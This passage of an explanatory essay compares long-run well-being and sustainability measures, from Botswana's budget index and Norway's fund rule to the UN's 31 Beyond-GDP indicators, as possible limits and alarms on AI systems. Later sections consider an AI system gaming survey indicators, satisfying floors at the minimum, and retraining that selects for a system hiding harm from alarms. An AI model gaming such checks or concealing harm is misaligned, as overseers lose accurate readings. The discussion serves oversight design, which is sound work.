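| What it protects best | the assets that support future well-being | the options of the least powerful people |
| What it could sacrifice | poor people's assets, and people's control over their institutions | particular freedoms, and the interests of people not yet born |
| Inputs an AI system could influence | prices, forecasts and the list of assets | the list of goals, the model of human behaviour and forecasts of its own conduct |
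| Evidence | national accounts and tests on historical data | simple models and one experiment on a grid |

Under the power metric, a gain in one freedom can still offset the loss of another. Suppose a person can vote for either of two parties, with a real effect on who governs, and can choose between four holidays. That makes eight combinations, or 3 bits of power. If an AI system takes away the vote and offers eight holidays instead, the person still has 3 bits. Wealth accounts need shadow prices to compare the value of a forest with that of a school. The power metric needs no prices, but whoever writes the list of goals makes a similar decision by choosing how finely to divide them.

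The metric can also miss dependence, because it counts what people can achieve given how the system is expected to behave. If an AI system ran the whole economy and granted most requests, people would appear very powerful even if they could do almost nothing without it. This would be close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even try to reduce human power. The system would then have a reason to make sure people could manage without it, but someone would also have to choose the size of that chance.

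Wealth has a historical record, and economists have tested genuine savings against it. Nobody can yet test human power this way, because no statistical office has a list of possible goals or estimates of how likely people are to reach them. Outsiders would also find it hard to check a figure that existed only inside the AI system's model of the world.

Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could pursue some other goal on the condition that long-run human power does not fall. They warn that the system might then have no permissible action, and the total could stay the same even if people lost a vote and gained four more holidays. Operators who wanted to protect the vote, or people's ability to switch the system off, would have to set a separate limit for each.

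## Policy trials: long-run indicators used as limits and alarms

Governments have set limits to protect the future for decades, mostly on their own spending. Some restrict how much of their country's mineral income they may spend. Others require officials to report on future generations, or at least consider them. None of these rules was written for an AI system, but they show how people respond when a long-run measure conflicts with something they want.

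### Botswana's Sustainable Budget Index

Botswana had 7 kilometres of tarred road just after independence in 1966. Diamonds then made it an upper-middle-income country, and at their peak minerals supplied 60% of government revenue. The diamonds will run out, so the government adopted Hartwick's idea of investing the proceeds in other assets, and tracked its compliance with a ratio:

Sustainable Budget Index = non-investment spending / non-mineral revenue

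Suppose a government collects 60 from taxes and 40 from minerals, and spends 54 on running costs. Its index is running costs divided by tax revenue, or 54/60 = 0.9. An index above 1 means that the government is using mineral money to cover some of its running costs.

The African Development Bank's *Botswana's Mineral Revenues, Expenditure and Savings Policy* (2016) calculates the index from 1983/84 to 2014/15 and finds it below 1 in most years. Over that period, Botswana received 406 billion pula from minerals, at 2012 prices, and spent 446 billion on infrastructure, education and health. A stricter count that excludes the running costs of health care and development spending on food and welfare still gives about 360 billion. By 2014 the country had over 6,600 kilometres of tarred road, and secondary school enrolment had grown from fewer than 2,000 pupils to about 170,000.

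It is hard to say how much of this the index caused. The government ran 15 budget surpluses in a row up to 1997/98 and made the index a formal guideline only in the mid-1990s, so it was already budgeting cautiously before then. The index also had no legal force. Parliament could pass any budget, and there was no penalty when the index went above 1 between 2001 and 2005. The index came back down as development, health and education took a much larger share of the budget.

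That recovery depended on what counts as investment. The index counts all spending on health and education, including nurses' salaries and HIV drugs, as investment in people. If Botswana had counted the running costs of health and education as ordinary spending, the index would have averaged 1.07 between 1976 and 2001. The development budget, which also counts as investment, included drought relief and military equipment. For example, a government with running costs of 66 and taxes of 60 has an index of 1.1, but if it relabels 12 of those costs as investment, the index drops to 0.9.

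The index also leaves out borrowing and the use of savings, because investment never counts against it. From 2006 it stayed well below 1, so an operator watching only the index up to 2015 would have had no reason to sound an alarm. Yet the government's net financial savings fell from 62% of GDP in 2008 to 14% in 2011, according to the African Development Bank. Spending savings in a global financial crisis is reasonable, but *Botswana Selected Issues* (Stuart, Meleshchuk and Eyraud, 2024), a staff paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that the government's deposits at the central bank had shrunk from 40% of GDP in 2008 to 4% by 2023.

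Botswana has one limit in law, which caps public debt at 40% of GDP. The cap had little effect while the government could spend its savings instead of borrowing. Once the savings had nearly gone, debt rose towards the cap. In 2025, at about the time the cap began to restrain the government, the IMF's directors generally agreed that a temporary increase in it was warranted. There may be good economic reasons for the increase.

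Botswana has also considered saving a fixed share of its mineral revenue, and a 2017 plan set the share at 40%. Stuart and colleagues advise against this kind of rule because a government could satisfy it without making the country any richer. For example, a government that receives 10 billion pula from minerals could deposit 4 billion in a fund and borrow 4 billion elsewhere. They recommend a target for the whole budget instead. They estimate that Botswana would need a lasting surplus of 1% of GDP to insure itself against shocks, and 2% to 4% to keep its wealth constant after inflation. Its deficits had averaged almost 4% over the previous decade.

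### Norway's fund rule

Norway puts the state's oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Since 2001, its governments have followed a guideline on how much to take out:

yearly withdrawal ≈ expected real return × value of the fund

Norway's government first assumed that its oil fund would earn a real return of 4% a year, and lowered that assumption to 3% in 2017. If the fund earns 3% after inflation, the government can spend 3 of every 100 dollars in it each year without reducing its real value. By 2025 the fund was worth about 2 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars for each Norwegian.

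The guideline applies over time, not strictly year by year, so a government may exceed it in a recession, as Norway's did during the pandemic. It has survived several changes of government. One advantage over Botswana's index is that withdrawals cover the gap between the government's spending and its non-oil revenue, so ministers can't easily enlarge the fund by borrowing elsewhere. They also wouldn't gain anything under this formula by relabelling nurses' salaries as investment. Another advantage is that most of the fund's assets have market prices that outsiders can check every day.

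Norway was already rich and well governed when it found oil, so its success doesn't show that the same formula would work elsewhere. The rule also protects only one asset. It puts no limit on the damage from burning the oil that Norway sells, and a rise in share prices allows more spending even if nothing else in the country has improved.

### Duties to consider the future

Wales took a broader approach with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The law requires public bodies to set objectives that serve seven national goals, including resilience and global responsibility, and to take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. A commissioner can review a public body's actions and make recommendations. The body must follow them or publish its reasons for refusing.

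The best-known test of the Act was a proposed motorway near Newport, which would have cost well over a billion pounds and crossed protected wetlands. The commissioner opposed it, and in 2019 the First Minister rejected it against the advice of a planning inspector. But he said the cost alone would have stopped the scheme, so the Act may not have changed the result. Parents who used the Act to challenge a school closure failed because a High Court judge found its duties too general for a court to enforce. In 2021 a committee of the Welsh Parliament reported that short-term funding and the large number of public bodies had slowed change.

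New Zealand's government presented its first well-being budget in 2019. A law passed the next year requires each government to state the well-being objectives behind its budget, and the Treasury to report on the country's well-being at least every four years. Ministers choose the objectives themselves, so the law restrains them very little. The government that took office in late 2023 dropped the well-being label from its budgets and later proposed repealing these duties. New Zealand is better evidence of how quickly a new majority can set such measures aside than of their success, although the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP lists it among the countries that have successfully built them into government.

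In the Netherlands, the national statistics office has published a monitor of "broad welfare" every year since 2018, timed for the day when ministers account to parliament for their spending. The monitor has separate sections on people's well-being now, the resources they will leave to later generations, and the effects of Dutch life on other countries, including losses there, which national wealth accounts usually miss. The office is independent of ministers, and its report doesn't oblige them to act.

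Another Dutch rule had much more force. European law protects certain heaths and bogs from excess nitrogen, most of which comes from farms, traffic and industry. From 2015, the Dutch government allowed new sources of nitrogen on the promise that later measures would reduce the total. In May 2019 the country's highest administrative court ruled that a permit couldn't rely on reductions that might never happen, which put thousands of building and farming projects in doubt. The limit worked because it was set as a physical quantity and backed by a legal duty and a court that could stop a project. For the four years before the ruling, though, the government had met it largely by counting reductions it had only promised.

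### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 a group of scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed similar physical limits for the whole Earth, called planetary boundaries. The nine boundaries cover processes such as climate change, freshwater use and biodiversity loss. To set each one, the scientists choose a measurable quantity, estimate the range in which the risk of serious damage becomes high, and put the boundary at the cautious end of that range. For carbon dioxide, the range runs from 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. The concentration was about 280 parts per million before industrialization and is now more than 420.

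In September 2025, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported that people had crossed seven of the nine boundaries, all except those for the ozone layer and fine particles in the air. The seventh to be crossed was ocean acidification, which is so close to its boundary that whether it counts as crossed depends partly on scientists' estimate of what the oceans were like before industrialization.

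Critics object that several of the boundaries have no known global threshold. Too much nitrogen, for example, damages Dutch heaths, while farmers in parts of Africa have too little to grow enough food. The world could stay under a global cap while the heaths died, and the cap could also keep fertilizer from people who need it. Rockström's group replies that a boundary marks where risk starts to rise and doesn't predict sudden collapse. This is a fair defence of the boundaries as warnings. The Expert Group makes the stronger claim that crossing them brings a high risk of irreparable damage to the planet. That claim is better supported for the climate than for freshwater or land use.

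Most of the boundaries would also need rewriting before an AI system could use them as limits. An order not to exceed 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide gives little guidance when the air is already above 420. Operators could instead forbid any plan that adds to the total, or give the system an allowance that shrinks each year. Someone would have to divide a global allowance among countries and projects, and the science behind the boundary can't determine how much each deserves.

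### The United Nations' 31 indicators

The most ambitious recent proposal came in May 2026, when the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP presented its report to governments. The group recommended a dashboard of 31 indicators that are kept separate instead of being added up. Close to half of them come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on.

| Part | Number of indicators | Examples |
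|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions, intactness of biodiversity |
| Current well-being | 14 | household income, loneliness, fine particles in city air |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | income inequality, wealth share of the richest 1% |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | one or two for each of five kinds of capital |

The five kinds of capital have separate entries, and data on most of them are patchy.

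| Capital | Indicator | Data available |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | net stock of produced capital | from national accounts |
| Human | young people not in education, work or training | about half of countries |
| Human | years of life lost to early death | regularly for 40 to 50 countries |
| Social | people who say most people can be trusted | 56% of countries, latest from 2022 |
| Institutional | people with confidence in the civil service | 56% of countries, latest from 2022 |
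| Natural | land, water, soil, minerals and ecosystems | about 44% of countries |

Only the entries for produced and natural capital measure stocks. The others are rough proxies, and a persuasive AI system could game the two survey measures. The Group acknowledges that the capital indicators need more work. It wants statisticians to agree on common rules for wealth accounting and to explore shadow prices for natural assets.

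The Group keeps the entries separate to avoid what it calls a "sustainability mirage", in which growth in produced or human capital hides ecological damage. For the same reason, it wants indicators of planetary boundaries alongside the capital accounts. It lists only two such indicators, emissions and biodiversity, and doesn't specify what level of either should stop a decision.

The members could not agree on a single headline number to set beside GDP, so they describe two options. One would adjust household income for inequality, raising a country's figure if its inequality is below a fixed reference level and lowering it if inequality is above. The other would also subtract for poor results in areas such as health and environmental quality, using weights based on people's preferences. Economists have estimated such weights for life expectancy but not yet for everything else. Both options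 start from current income, so neither would show whether a country was running down the assets it will need later.

Reactions to the report are divided over the same question. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed about a dozen of them and found broad agreement that GDP is not enough, but little on what should come next. United Nations University argues that a headline index is critical because scattered indicators often fail to guide decisions.

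According to the United Nations (2026), a paper drawing on more than 160 submissions went to member states in September, and views remained divided on whether to have no headline number, a few of them or one composite index. Talks between governments resumed in November, led by Spain and Malaysia, with the aim of a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data. No country has yet used the new dashboard to block a decision.

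### One index or separate floors

Suppose an AI system is rewarded for increasing produced capital and has three plans. Each kind of capital starts at 100. Operators could check the plans with an index, requiring the average to stay at 100 or above, or with separate floors, requiring each kind of capital to stay at 80 or above.

| Plan | Produced | Natural | Institutional | Average | Index check | Floors |
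|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 60 | 90 | 110 | passes | fails |
| B | 140 | 80 | 80 | 100 | passes | passes |
| C | 110 | 98 | 98 | 102 | passes | passes |

With the index, the system chooses plan A and gives up two-fifths of natural capital. The floors rule out A, but the system then chooses B over C and reduces both of the other assets to the minimum. Raising every floor to 100 would forbid all three plans, including C, which many people might want.

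Floors can also conflict. In a drought, a river may need 60 units of water to keep its fish alive while the crops need 50, and only 100 are available, so no plan can meet both floors. Operators could decide in advance which one gives way, or have the system stop and ask. If they let the system weigh the fish against the crops, it is using an index again, in the cases where the stakes are highest.

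A long list of alarms will also produce frequent false ones. If each of 31 indicators has an independent 5% chance of giving a false alarm in a year, there is an 80% chance of at least one. People who investigate false alarms in most years will probably stop taking the alarms seriously. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each indicator would need a yearly false-alarm rate of about one in 600, and surveys of trust or loneliness are far too imprecise for that. A more practical design would set a few firm limits on irreversible losses and use the other indicators to decide where to look more closely.

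### How much damage fits inside a reporting lag

The Expert Group puts the average lag for several of its indicators at two to four years, and some of the data are much older. In early 2026, the latest figures for fine particles in city air were from 2019, and those for healthy life expectancy were from 2021. The biodiversity series ended in 2014. Data on partner violence covered a single year, 2018.

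Such delays matter less when the thing being measured changes slowly. The loss that builds up before anyone can respond is roughly:

unseen loss = speed of damage × (reporting lag + time to decide and act)

Suppose an aquifer's water level is one metre above the point where wells fail, and figures on the level take two years to arrive. If farmers lower the water by 1 centimetre a month, it has dropped 24 centimetres when the first figures arrive, and there is still time to act. If AI agents manage the pumps and lower it by 10 centimetres a month, the wells fail after ten months, more than a year before the first warning.

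The same formula gives the maximum rate at which the agents could safely lower the water. That rate is 4 centimetres a month with a two-year lag and an immediate response, and 50 centimetres a month with monthly readings and another month to respond.

Better statistics will close only part of the gap. The Group asks for at least annual figures, which would be a large improvement for most countries but still too slow for the pumps. At a United Nations event in July 2026, George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme pointed out that feelings of safety and happiness shift from day to day, while natural capital changes over decades. According to the United Nations, he admitted that no one has yet worked out how to make policy for both timescales at once.

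One way to avoid the lag is to check plans before anyone carries them out. Parliament does this when it applies a budget rule to next year's spending, and the Dutch court did it when it looked at permits instead of waiting for the heaths to die. Operators could likewise limit how much water an AI system may pump, how much land it may clear or how many permits it may seek in a month, all of which they can measure immediately. The weakness is that someone independent of the system has to forecast how much harm each litre, hectare or permit will do.

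### What a check on an AI system would need

A trial would first need independent data. Norway comes closest to having it, because markets price most of its fund's assets. For forests and groundwater, operators would need sensors and field visits that the AI system doesn't control. Many of the indicators on the United Nations dashboard come from governments' own statistical offices, which is a problem if the AI system works for the same government. The Group's figures for life satisfaction and loneliness come from Gallup, a private polling company. The Group would like countries to run these surveys themselves, which makes sense for coverage but would remove one outside source.

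Operators would also have to keep the indicators out of training, which is hard. They can't keep the indicators secret, because a system can read about all 31 on the internet, but they can avoid rewarding it for good readings. Even then, if they retrain the system each time an alarm goes off and stop once it no longer does, they select for a system that doesn't set off the alarm, which may be one that does no harm or one that hides it. A partial remedy is to hold back some measurements, such as those from wells at undisclosed sites, and never use them to decide how to train the system. If the public wells look healthy and the hidden ones don't, the public readings may be misleading. Operators can use this test only a few times before it also begins to shape the system.

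Finally, someone must be able to act on a bad reading. The trials differ most on this point.

| Measure | Who could act on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana's budget index | ministers and parliament, with no penalty | stayed below 1 in most years while savings later ran down |
| Norway's fund rule | ministers and parliament | broadly followed, and the fund kept growing |
| Wales's future-generations duties | public bodies, with a commissioner to advise | one famous refusal, which cost alone would explain |
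| New Zealand's well-being objectives | the government that chose them | the next government dropped the label |
| Dutch monitor of broad welfare | parliament, if it wishes | yearly reports, with no duty to respond |
| Dutch nitrogen limits | a court | permits halted after four years of compliance on paper |

The court was the only one of these bodies that stood outside the government and could stop it. A similar body for AI would need the legal right to suspend a system, the technical means to do so, and staff who could tell a real breach from a faulty sensor. It would also need a way to keep essential services running during a suspension, because the people in charge might hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals and power stations depended on, even when the reading was clear.
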